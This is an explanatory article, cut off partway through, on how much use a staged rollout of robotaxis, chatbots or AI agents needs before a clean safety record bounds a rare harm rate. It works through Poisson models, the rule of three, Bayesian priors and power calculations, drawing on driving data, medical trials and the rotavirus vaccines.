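# How much exposure a staged rollout needs to detect or bound a rare harm: robotaxis, chatbots and AI agents

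## Stages, exposure and harm rates

A staged rollout releases a product in steps, called stages, each with a limit on who may use it, where, or how much. Operators of robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) expand this way, as do developers of AI chatbots and AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running code or sending e-mail). Each stage limits the damage a dangerous system can do and provides evidence that the operator or a regulator uses to decide whether to allow a larger release. These two purposes conflict, because if a stage is small enough to make harm unlikely, even a dangerous system may complete it without hurting anyone. How much use a stage needs before the absence of harm is informative depends on how rare the harm is, how people define and count it, and what they want to conclude.

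### The two ladders

A robotaxi rollout usually starts with a safety driver, a trained employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. The company then removes the safety driver and carries only its own employees, then invited riders, then anyone in the area, and repeats these stages in other cities. Waymo (2022), Alphabet's robotaxi company, described the early stages when it announced a move into downtown Phoenix. Employees would hail trips with a specialist behind the wheel, and invited members of the public would follow. The order had hardly changed four years later. In *From the road* (2026), a July update, Waymo announced that driverless cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would carry employees first and the public soon after.

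California requires part of this sequence. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. For light vehicles, each testing phase must cover 50,000 miles. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

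Companies go through these stages more than once. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) records that employees again rode first when the company took its driverless cars onto freeways, although the public had been using the service on Phoenix's surface streets for years. The company also puts a specialist back on board when it introduces a new vehicle model. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company decides on readiness for one configuration under one set of conditions, and decides again when the software, the vehicle or the operating area changes.

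An AI rollout begins with pre-release tests, in which staff and hired specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour. The company then lets its own employees use the model for real work, gives access to selected outside testers, sells it to paying users, and eventually offers it to everyone. In a further step, the developer gives the model tools so that it can act as an agent, possibly without changing who can use it. An agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting files, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only when a person acts on it. Developers merge or reorder some of these steps, and they start again from the tests with each new model.

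Staged rollouts of robotaxis and AI models differ most in how quickly use accumulates. A robotaxi company has to build each car and wait for it to drive the miles, while an AI developer can release a finished model to a very large number of people in a day. But harm from robotaxis is easier to detect. A crash leaves a damaged car, sensor recordings and often a police report, whereas a conversation that nudged somebody toward harm may leave nothing that the developer ever looks at.

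### Exposure and the harm rate

Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could occur. The usual unit for a robotaxi is the mile, though trips or hours would also work. For a chatbot it is the conversation, and for an agent it is the run (one task from start to finish) or the single action. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, takes two criteria for a good unit from insurance mathematics: it should rise in proportion to the expected loss, and it should be inexpensive for an outsider to obtain and verify. Miles easily meet the second criterion if the operator publishes them. The US federal order that requires operators to report crashes does not require them to report mileage, so nobody can compute a crash rate from those reports alone.

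The first part of the test is harder, because miles are not all alike. Scanlon and colleagues report that human drivers had a lower crash rate in the areas of San Francisco where one company first tested than in the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser districts, and the human crash rate for the areas it drove in rose to more than 30% above the county's. The same number of miles therefore carried more risk at the later stage. Miles also differ in whether a safety driver is on board. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that the company had driven more than 20 million miles since 2009, most of them with a trained operator who could take over. Those miles are exposure to the car and operator together. Direct exposure to what the public will get comes only from rider-only miles, which have no human driver or safety operator behind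 the wheel.

The choice of unit also matters for agents, because one run may contain hundreds of actions. An agent that goes badly wrong on one action in 10,000 will do so in about one run in 50, if each run contains 200 actions and failures are independent.

The harm rate is the expected number of harms of a stated kind per unit of exposure. For vehicles, *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) defines it as the expected number of hazardous events over a reference distance. People infer the rate from an observed count of harms and the exposure, with an uncertainty that depends mostly on the size of the count.

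### Fixing the harm before counting it

A serious harm is one that reaches a severity threshold set beforehand. Road safety already has such thresholds, and Waymo uses two relevant ones on the safety page where it publishes its crash data. "Any-injury-reported" covers every crash in which any road user is injured, however slightly. "Serious injury or worse" covers crashes in which a police report codes at least one person as incapacitated or killed. Developers of chatbots and agents have no thresholds as settled as these, so they have to decide for themselves whether to count a dangerous answer, a user following it, or a resulting injury as the harm.

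The number of events available to study depends on how severe a harm must be to count. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of how to predict injury severity, assembled 1,477 crashes that involved automated driving systems. Of these, 141 caused an injury, and in 32 the worst injury was moderate or more severe. The human benchmark rates with which companies compare their cars also fall as severity rises. On Waymo's page, human drivers in its operating areas have 3.77 any-injury crashes per million miles and 0.21 crashes with serious injury or worse, a ratio of 18 to 1. Deaths are rarer still. Scanlon and colleagues give a rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles for the whole United States in 2024, or 0.012 per million.

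A good result at one level of severity does not guarantee a good result at the next. A car might have few minor collisions but still occasionally fail to brake at high speed. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore requires the system to outperform human drivers at each of three injury levels separately, with a safety margin.

Besides severity, the definition has to specify whose fault counts. The same framework excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but excludes those in which nothing touched its vehicle or the vehicle was in a valid parking space. These choices can change the total considerably, because in the 1,477 crashes the automated vehicle was most often stopped or parked.

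Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving about 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. The same events therefore give a rate of 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo points out that a company naturally counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its figure with the national number of crashes makes it look worse than it is. The deaths per mile above are a count of people, so they match neither unit.

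Each of these decisions has several defensible options, so analysts have to make them before they start counting. An analyst who has already seen the data can try one threshold after another and publish whichever makes the system look best or worst. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo and so have an interest in the outcome, warn that this temptation grows with the data, because more exposure makes more subdivisions large enough to test. They recommend that companies and regulators publish the benchmark and the outcomes they plan to study, ideally before the cars have driven any miles or while the mileage is still low. Researchers can choose the study period later, but they should fix it before they begin the analysis.

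### The Poisson model

With the harm and the exposure fixed, a simple model connects them. Let r be the harm rate and n the exposure. The expected number of harms is then r times n, written rn. The actual number varies by luck around this figure, and the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives the chance of each possible count k:

P(k harms) = (rn)^k · exp(−rn) / k!

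When k = 0, the formula reduces to exp(−rn), which is the chance of no harm at all. Direct calculation also gives this result. If each use goes wrong with probability r, the chance that all n uses go right is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly exp(−rn) when r is small.

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a stage of 10,000 conversations will produce one dangerous answer on average. The chance of seeing none, and so missing the fault the stage was meant to reveal, is exp(−1), or 37%. The chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. If the developer sees none and therefore opens the next stage to a million conversations, it should expect about 100 dangerous answers.

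The model also puts California's 50,000 miles in context. The table assumes a car as dangerous as the average human driver, using the benchmark rates given earlier. For each kind of harm, it shows the probability that the car completes a given distance without one.

| Harm counted | Rate per million miles | No harm in 50,000 miles | No harm in 1 million miles | No harm in 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
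| Any injury | 3.77 | 83% | 2% | practically 0% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 99% | 81% | 12% |
| Death (national rate, counted in people) | 0.012 | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

A car with ten times the human rate of serious-injury crashes would still drive 50,000 miles without one about 90% of the time. The mileage requirement can expose very poor driving and give engineers material to work on, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of serious injury, so the safety case has to provide that evidence.

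These figures assume that the harm rate per mile or conversation is constant, both during the stage and afterward. They also assume that harms occur independently, so that one does not change the chance of another, and that every harm is counted.

For driving, Morton and colleagues defend the independence assumption because the events are very rare and arise from chance encounters on the road. They are more guarded about the constant rate, since it requires testing to cover the whole operating domain evenly, and some parts of that domain are harder to test than others. The third assumption, that every event is counted, holds fairly well for robotaxis, whose operators must report even minor crashes. It holds less well for the human drivers they are compared with, since a federal estimate cited by Waymo is that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. All three assumptions hold less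 well for AI systems. Independence is a problem because many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, so failures can cluster.

### Three questions about one record

Whether a stage "went well" may mean whether the harm has occurred at all, how high its rate could still be, or whether the rate is below some benchmark. The same record can be enough to answer the first question but not the other two.

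*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that Google's early fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode with trained operators on board. It had been in 11 crashes, two of which involved an injury and none a death. A single injury crash is enough to show that such crashes can happen and to give engineers something to repair, but it is little evidence of how often they happen.

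The upper bound is the highest harm rate still compatible with the record at a stated confidence, which is 95% one-sided unless another level is given. For a record with no harm, it is about 3 divided by the exposure (the rule of three). The absence of deaths in 1.3 million miles therefore rules out only death rates above roughly 2.3 per million miles, more than 200 times the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million that Kalra and Paddock used. Two injury crashes in that distance are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.8 per million miles, around six times the human figure of 0.77 reported injuries per million. This comparison is rough because it sets crashes against injured people.

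The data could not show whether the fleet was safer than human drivers. Over 1.3 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about one injury and 0.014 deaths. The fleet's two injury crashes are no evidence that it was worse, because chance alone would produce two or more about a quarter of the time. Human drivers would almost certainly have had no deaths over that distance either, so the fleet's zero deaths are no evidence that it was better. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison by Myra Blanco and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which found that the fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage but had not driven enough miles to support a conclusion about injuries or deaths.

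The questions also require very different amounts of exposure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a car's reported-injury rate is 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about forty times as many miles as showing that its rate is no higher than theirs when no injuries occur.

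## What a stage without harm proves

A clean record makes high harm rates implausible, but it never shows that the rate is zero. The more exposure the record covers, the lower the rates it can exclude. The formula for the chance of no harm, exp(−rn), is enough to calculate this limit.

### The rule of three

As the rate r rises, exp(−rn) falls. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

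exp(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

r ≈ 3/n

At any higher rate, a stage of this size would produce at least one harm more than 95% of the time. A developer with 10,000 harm-free chatbot conversations can therefore exclude rates above 3 in 10,000, but not the rate of 1 in 10,000 from the earlier example.

The rule became known through Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits one of that paper's examples. A contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients who received it had such a reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve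 times the known risk of the old one. Even if the new agent were just as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of 167 patients had a serious reaction.

Surgeons had the same problem when keyhole operations became common. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. They add that a small series has a high bound because it provides less evidence, not because the operation was more dangerous there. The approximation works well above about 30 cases, and even with 20 it gives 15% where the exact figure is 14%.

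The next table turns the rule around and gives the exposure that each bound requires.

| Harm rate to exclude | Exposure with no harm, 95% confidence | Exposure with no harm, 99% confidence | Exposure with one harm, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
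| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

Human drivers' death rate per mile is close to the 1 in 100 million row, which is why Kalra and Paddock calculated a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. If California's 50,000 test miles pass without harm, they rule out only rates above 60 per million miles, which is 16 times the human benchmark for any-injury crashes.

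### When harms do occur

A stage with one or two harms still gives an upper bound on the harm rate. The bound is m divided by the exposure, where m is the expected number of harms at which a count as low as the actual one would have only a 5% chance. With one harm, the chance of counting none or one is exp(−m)(1 + m), which equals 0.05 when m is 4.74, so the bound is 4.74 divided by the exposure.

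| Harms counted | Multiplier at 95% | Multiplier at 99% | 95% bound as a multiple of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | – |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 1.7 |

A first harm raises the upper bound on the harm rate by less than the public may expect. Three million miles without harm put the bound at 1 per million miles, and one harm in the same distance raises it to about 1.6 per million. To get back to 1 per million, the operator would have to drive another 1.7 million miles without a second harm.

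Extending the stage in this way weakens the test, however. A car whose true rate is exactly 1 harm per million miles has a 5% chance of completing the first 3 million miles without causing a harm. It also has a 2.6% chance of causing one harm in that distance and none in the extension, so its total chance of passing is 7.6%. Each further extension after another harm would increase that chance. An operator who wants to keep the error at 5% has to set the extension rules in advance and use a stricter multiplier.

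### What 95% confidence means

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains what a 95% upper bound means in classical statistics after a clean record of driving. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failure in those miles would be at most 5%. The bound therefore limits how often a dangerous system would pass the test. The probability that a particular system is dangerous also depends on what was likely before the test, so the bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies below it.

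In a hypothetical group of 100 products that each go through a stage of n units, 90 have a harm rate of 3/n and ten are harmless. Between four and five of the dangerous products would cause no harm during the stage by luck. Counting the ten harmless products, about 31% of the clean records would then belong to dangerous ones. If 90 products were harmless and ten dangerous, the figure would be below 1%, even though the upper bound would be the same.

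Bayesian statistics includes this background explicitly. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the record. The result, the posterior, does give a probability that the rate is below some value. With a flat prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the 95% bound after a clean record is about 3/(n + 1). In the contrast-agent example this is 1.79%, compared with 1.80% from the rule of three. Someone who really starts from a flat prior can therefore say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the rule-of-three bound.

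The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1. After a clean record, it gives a bound of about 1.9/n, or 1.1% for the contrast agent. An operator who adopts it needs roughly a third less exposure to make the same claim, solely because of the choice of prior.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that no default prior is neutral when the count is zero. Shifting more of the prior's weight toward the extremes can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. Both the flat and the Jeffreys prior assume an even chance that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction, which no radiologist would believe. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that expresses what people know. In their example, the doctors expect the new agent to have the same risk as the old one on average, and are 95% sure that the risk is at most five times as high. After 167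 patients without a reaction, this prior gives a bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

Most of that reassurance comes from the doctors' assumptions, because 167 patients provide little evidence about risks this low. The assumptions are reasonable for a drug that closely resembles an older one with a long record. A developer would find it much harder to defend relying this heavily on prior assumptions about a new kind of AI agent.

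Zhao and colleagues try to limit this dependence with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at least a hundred times lower than human drivers'. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief. If a company wants to show that its car is no deadlier than a human driver, that prior puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above the human one. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1 and must roughly double, to 19 to 1, for 95% confidence. This takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of what the classical method requires. If the company starts with only 10% confidence, the odds must rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. As in the example of the batch with ninety dangerous products, this is more evidence than the rule of three gives.

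Strong confidence requires many more miles if a death occurs. To show a death rate below about 4 per billion miles after one death, an analyst with a flat prior needs 1.15 billion miles and one with the Jeffreys prior needs 948 million. The conservative method needs 3.88 billion, even with 90% initial confidence. A death would be very unlikely if the car were as safe as the company believed, so it is strong evidence that the car is more dangerous.

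Under any of these readings, the upper bound is a limit, not a best estimate, and using it in further calculations can mislead. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her calculated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. Using the seemingly cautious bound therefore understated her risk by a factor of about three.

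Adding bounds together causes a different error, which is to overstate the total risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's overstatement of risk compounds when people combine several probabilities. Suppose a developer tracks ten kinds of harm and finds none of them in n conversations. Each kind has an upper bound of 3/n, so the ten bounds add up to 30/n. But because the developer has seen no harm of any kind, the upper bound on the total rate is 3/n.

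### The expected cost of learning

Under the rule of three, excluding a harm rate of r takes a stage of 3/r units. If the true rate were r, a stage of that size would cause three harms on average. Excluding a lower rate takes more exposure, but this average is the same whether r is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

| True rate, compared with the rate tested | Expected harms in the full stage | Expected harms if the operator stops at the first | Chance of a clean record |
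|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 0.95 | 5% |
| One third | 1 | 0.63 | 37% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 0.26 | 74% |
| One hundredth | 0.03 | 0.03 | 97% |

This makes a clean record look like a lucky gamble. The operator learns that the rate is below r by exposing people to a product that might have had that rate, and some of those people, such as pedestrians near a robotaxi, never agreed to take part. If the harm is death, the three deaths expected at that rate are a lot to risk for a statistical bound.

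The usual reply is that a good product causes little harm during the stage. If its true rate of harm is a hundredth of the tested rate, the full stage causes 0.03 harms on average, and 97% of such stages pass without harm. For robotaxis, the added harm is also smaller than the total, because many of the passengers would otherwise have faced the risk of travelling with a human driver. A stage causes extra deaths only to the extent that the car is more dangerous than what it replaces.

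But this reply depends on what the operator believes about the rate before the stage begins. An operator who is 90% sure that the rate is a hundredth of r, and otherwise thinks it equals r, should expect 0.33 harms from the full stage. An operator who is only 10% sure should expect 2.7. Zhao and colleagues say that simulation and checks of the safety systems must provide enough confidence to justify testing on public roads. Evidence from before the stage therefore both shortens it and makes the risk to the first users acceptable.

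Stopping at the first harm helps most when the product is bad, reducing the expected number of harms from three to about one. This works only if the operator notices the harm quickly and can halt all use at once. When reports arrive weeks late, or many copies of a model are already running, several more people may be hurt before anyone acts.

### The rotavirus vaccines

Vaccine developers have faced this problem with a harm that affected about 1 in 10,000 children. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and CDC, the US public health agency, estimated in 1999 that it killed 600,000 children under five worldwide each year. RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against it, reached American infants in 1998. In intussusception, one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed this condition, compared with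 1 of 4,633 in the control groups.

The vaccinated infants had about twice the rate of the others, but there were only six cases, too few to show that the vaccine was responsible. The State of Oregon gave a p-value of 0.67, so differences at least this large would be common even if the vaccine had no effect. It also noted that three of the five cases among vaccinated infants came six or seven days after a dose. The package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect, and the national vaccination programme went ahead.

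Less than a year later, after 15 reports of the condition in vaccinated infants, the authorities suspended vaccination. A national study then found that the odds of the condition were about 22 times higher 3 to 14 days after the first dose. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) gives the risk as one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, while *Rotavirus Vaccines* puts it between 1 in 4,670 and 1 in 9,474. At 1 in 10,000, the vaccine would have caused about one extra case in the trials, and some infants develop the condition without it. When CDC published the withdrawal of the recommendation, it wrote that the trials had shown RotaShield to be "safe and effective", but they were far too small to establish that the vaccine was safe with respect to a harm this rare.

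The US Food and Drug Administration then required the makers of the next two vaccines to run trials large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's. *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006) describes GSK's trial of Rotarix, which enrolled 63,225 infants and gave about half of them the vaccine. Merck planned to enroll at least 60,000 infants in its trial of RotaTeq, with half on the vaccine and half on placebo. Under the rule of three, 30,000 vaccinated infants is the number needed to exclude a risk of 1 in 10,000.

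Merck's statisticians could not use the rule itself, because the condition also occurs without any vaccine. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) reports that they expected eight cases in the two groups combined even if the vaccine was harmless, so they compared the groups. With eight cases, the trial would pass only if no more than four were among vaccinated infants, which would put the upper limit for the relative risk at 10 or less. If the results at 60,000 infants did not meet this standard, Merck would add 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000 in total, and the analysis would allow for the repeated looks at the data.

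A relative risk of up to 10 is a loose standard, and the protection came mainly from an independent board that monitored cases as they arrived. The board could recommend stopping as soon as the vaccine group had significantly more cases. In simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of triggering a false alarm. A vaccine with RotaShield's risk would have reached a stopping boundary 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which of two CDC studies was used to estimate the risk. Without early stopping, such a vaccine would have caused about three extra cases among 30,000 infants, the same number as in the table above.

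Trial staff also checked actively for the harm. They contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed the follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. Six vaccinated infants and five on placebo developed the condition within 42 days of a dose. Heyse and colleagues still caution that no single study can prove the absence of risk.

Their caution was justified, because monitoring in several countries found about 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants once the two vaccines were in general use. Among the roughly 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial, a risk of that size would have caused between 0.3 and 2 extra cases. By the rule of three, excluding a risk of 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 vaccinated infants without a single case. The number needed would be higher in practice because some cases occur naturally.

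Health authorities kept both vaccines because by then they could compare the harm with a measured benefit. Yen and colleagues report an estimate that vaccinating the babies born in one year in the United States prevents 53,444 hospital stays for rotavirus and causes 35 to 166 for intussusception.

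## Showing that a system is better or worse than a benchmark

Many decisions depend on whether a system causes harm more or less often than a benchmark, such as human drivers in the same area or a chatbot's previous version. A system in wide use will usually have caused some harms, so the analyst has to judge whether their number differs from the number expected at the benchmark rate by more than chance would explain.

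### False alarms, misses and power

An analyst testing for a difference can conclude that one exists when it does not (a false alarm) or fail to find one that does exist (a miss). Power is the probability that a study of a given size will detect a real difference, so a study with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing it. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and aim for 80% power.

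The consequences of these errors depend on the claim. If a company wants to show that its car is safer than human drivers, a false alarm leads people to trust a car that is no safer, while a miss delays a car that would have saved lives. If a regulator wants to show that the car is more dangerous, a false alarm takes an acceptable car off the road, while a miss leaves a dangerous one there. The conventional levels allow a miss rate four times the false alarm rate. This is cautious when a company is trying to show that its car is safer, but it favours the company over the public when a regulator is trying to show that the car is more dangerous.

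### The exposure a comparison needs

Let B be the number of harms that the benchmark rate would produce over the exposure in the study. Let A be the true fractional reduction in the harm rate, so a system with A = 0.2 has a rate 20% below the benchmark.

A Poisson count with an average of B has a standard deviation of √B. If the system were no better than the benchmark, its count would fall below B − 1.645√B only about 5% of the time, so the analyst treats a count below that line as evidence of improvement. The improved system causes (1 − A)B harms on average, and 80% of the time its count stays below (1 − A)B + 0.842√((1 − A)B). The study has 80% power when the two limits meet:

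(1 − A)B + 0.842√((1 − A)B) = B − 1.645√B

B = [(1.645 + 0.842√(1 − A)) / A]²

Because A is squared in the denominator, halving a small difference roughly quadruples the exposure needed to detect it. The formula gives 144 benchmark harms for a 20% reduction and 20 for a 50% reduction. It relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when counts are small, so the next table uses exact Poisson probabilities. The figures in miles are based on the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The figures in conversations are based on an assumed rate for an older chatbot of one dangerous answer per 10,000 conversations.

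| True reduction | Harms expected at the benchmark rate | Highest count that shows an improvement | Power | Miles, for deaths | Conversations, for dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 141 | 121 | 80% | 12.9 billion | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 19.4 | 12 | 82% | 1.8 billion | 194,000 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 2 | 87% | 578 million | 63,000 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 0 | 86% | 275 million | 30,000 |

In the second row, human drivers would cause 19.4 deaths on average over 1.8 billion miles, and a fleet half as deadly would cause 9.7. Twelve deaths or fewer would show that the fleet is safer, since human drivers would cause so few only 5% of the time. The fleet has an 82% chance of meeting this standard.

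The last column assumes that the developer finds every dangerous answer and already knows the older model's rate.

### The RAND mileages

In a study at the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked three questions about test driving. They answered each for deaths, reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles).

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes | Power |
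|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no harm occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million | Not included |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million | Not included |
| The rate is below the human rate, when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million | 80% |

The first row comes from n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence and R is the chance of completing one mile without the harm. This is the exact form of the rule of three.

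The second row concerns how precisely the fleet's death rate can be estimated. After x harms, the two-sided 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate above and below it. Narrowing this margin to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the fleet's death rate equals that of human drivers.

For the third row, let H be the human rate and λ the car's:

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ)]²

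This resembles the formula for B, but uses the car's smaller standard deviation in both terms. It requires 124 benchmark deaths where the exact test requires 141, which is why the RAND figure is 11 billion miles and the earlier table has 12.9 billion. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for the same 20% improvement. That calculation leaves out the 0.842, so a study of that size would have only a 50% chance of showing that the car is safer.

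The most quoted figure, 275 million miles, is for the easiest of the three questions and does not account for the chance that a good car would get that far without a death. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers has a 9% chance of doing so, and one that is twice as safe has a 22% chance. To have an 80% chance, a car would have to be about 93% safer than human drivers. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to 435 million miles.

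The third row requires billions of miles because it assumes a modest improvement. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". Showing an 80% improvement takes 578 million, about a twentieth of what a 20% improvement takes. Their test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, covers 22 million miles a year and would need 26 years to drive 578 million. A fleet of 3,000 cars on the same schedule would need less than a year.

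The third formula is also unreliable for large improvements. It uses a bell-curve approximation that Kalra and Paddock consider suitable when the expected number of failures exceeds 30, and at 80% power this holds only for improvements of up to about 30%. For a 90% improvement the formula gives 70 million miles, which cannot be right, because their first formula requires 275 million miles even when nobody dies. An exact test needs 435 million miles.

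They also conclude that a safer car is harder to assess. This is true if the aim is to measure its death rate precisely, since a car with a tenth of the human death rate would need to drive 88 billion miles to measure its rate to within 20%. But showing that this car is safer than human drivers takes only the 435 million miles just mentioned. A regulator deciding whether to allow more cars needs this comparison far more than the precise rate.

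Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion stands for small improvements. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a fleet that is 20% safer would cause 99. No company could complete this test before release, because the evidence would have to come from a large public service. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend supplementing road testing with simulation and other methods, running pilot studies before widespread use, and changing regulations as evidence arrives.

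A regulator could also accept a non-inferiority test, in which a company has to show only that its car is not worse than human drivers by more than a set margin. If the margin is 20% and the car is really 20% safer, the required distance falls from about 13 billion miles to 3.7 billion. However, the regulator could then approve a car that is somewhat deadlier than human drivers.

The calculations so far treat the human rate as fixed and known, which Kalra and Paddock say makes their own figures optimistic. They cite a study suggesting that official counts miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The human rate also changes over time. Deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car 20% safer than the human drivers of 1994 would have been more dangerous than those of 2013. If the benchmark came from human drivers who covered only as many miles as the fleet, chance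 would affect both counts, and showing a 20% improvement would take about twice the exposure.

### Why danger shows sooner than safety

Showing that a very dangerous car is worse than human drivers takes far fewer miles than showing that a very safe one is better. The next table gives the exposure needed for an 80% chance of detecting a deadlier car, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

| Car's death rate compared with human drivers' | Human deaths expected | Deaths needed to show it is worse | Miles |
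|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.1 | 15 | 830 million |
| 5 times | 1.1 | 4 | 101 million |
| 10 times | 0.30 | 2 | 27.5 million |
| 100 times | 0.016 | 1 | 1.5 million |

Over 27.5 million miles, human drivers would cause 0.3 deaths on average, and two or more only 3.7% of the time. Two deaths over that distance are therefore good evidence that a self-driving car is worse than human drivers. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause three deaths on average and have an 80% chance of causing at least two. Bounding a car's death rate at the human level takes ten times the distance, 275 million miles without a death.

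This asymmetry arises because a dangerous car causes deaths that would be surprising at the human rate. The only evidence from a safe car is an absence of deaths, which becomes surprising only once human drivers would have caused about three over the same distance. A dangerous car therefore takes fewer miles to identify, but this advantage shrinks as the car's death rate gets closer to the human rate. Showing that a car is twice as deadly as human drivers takes 830 million miles, almost half the 1.8 billion needed to show that a car is half as deadly.

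A small stage is therefore more useful for screening out very bad systems than for approving good ones. Even so, a death would be 80% likely in California's 50,000 test miles only if the car were about 3,000 times as deadly as a human driver.

A regulator who worries more about misses than false alarms could act on a single death within the 27.5 million miles. This rule would catch 95% of cars that are ten times as deadly as human drivers, but it would also stop 26% of cars that are as safe as human drivers.

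### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators immediately compared the death with the number of miles Uber had driven.

That number is uncertain. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber’s AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+ Autonomous Miles*, which carries an announcement from Uber and the chip maker Nvidia, reports more than 2 million miles since the first city trials in 2016. Streetsblog USA's *If Self-Driving Cars Aren't Safer Than Human Drivers* (2018) cites a report that Uber passed 2 million in September 2017 and was adding a million every 100 days. At that pace, it would have been close to 4 million by the crash. Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018)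 puts the total at about 3 million and the rate for human drivers at one death per 86 million miles.

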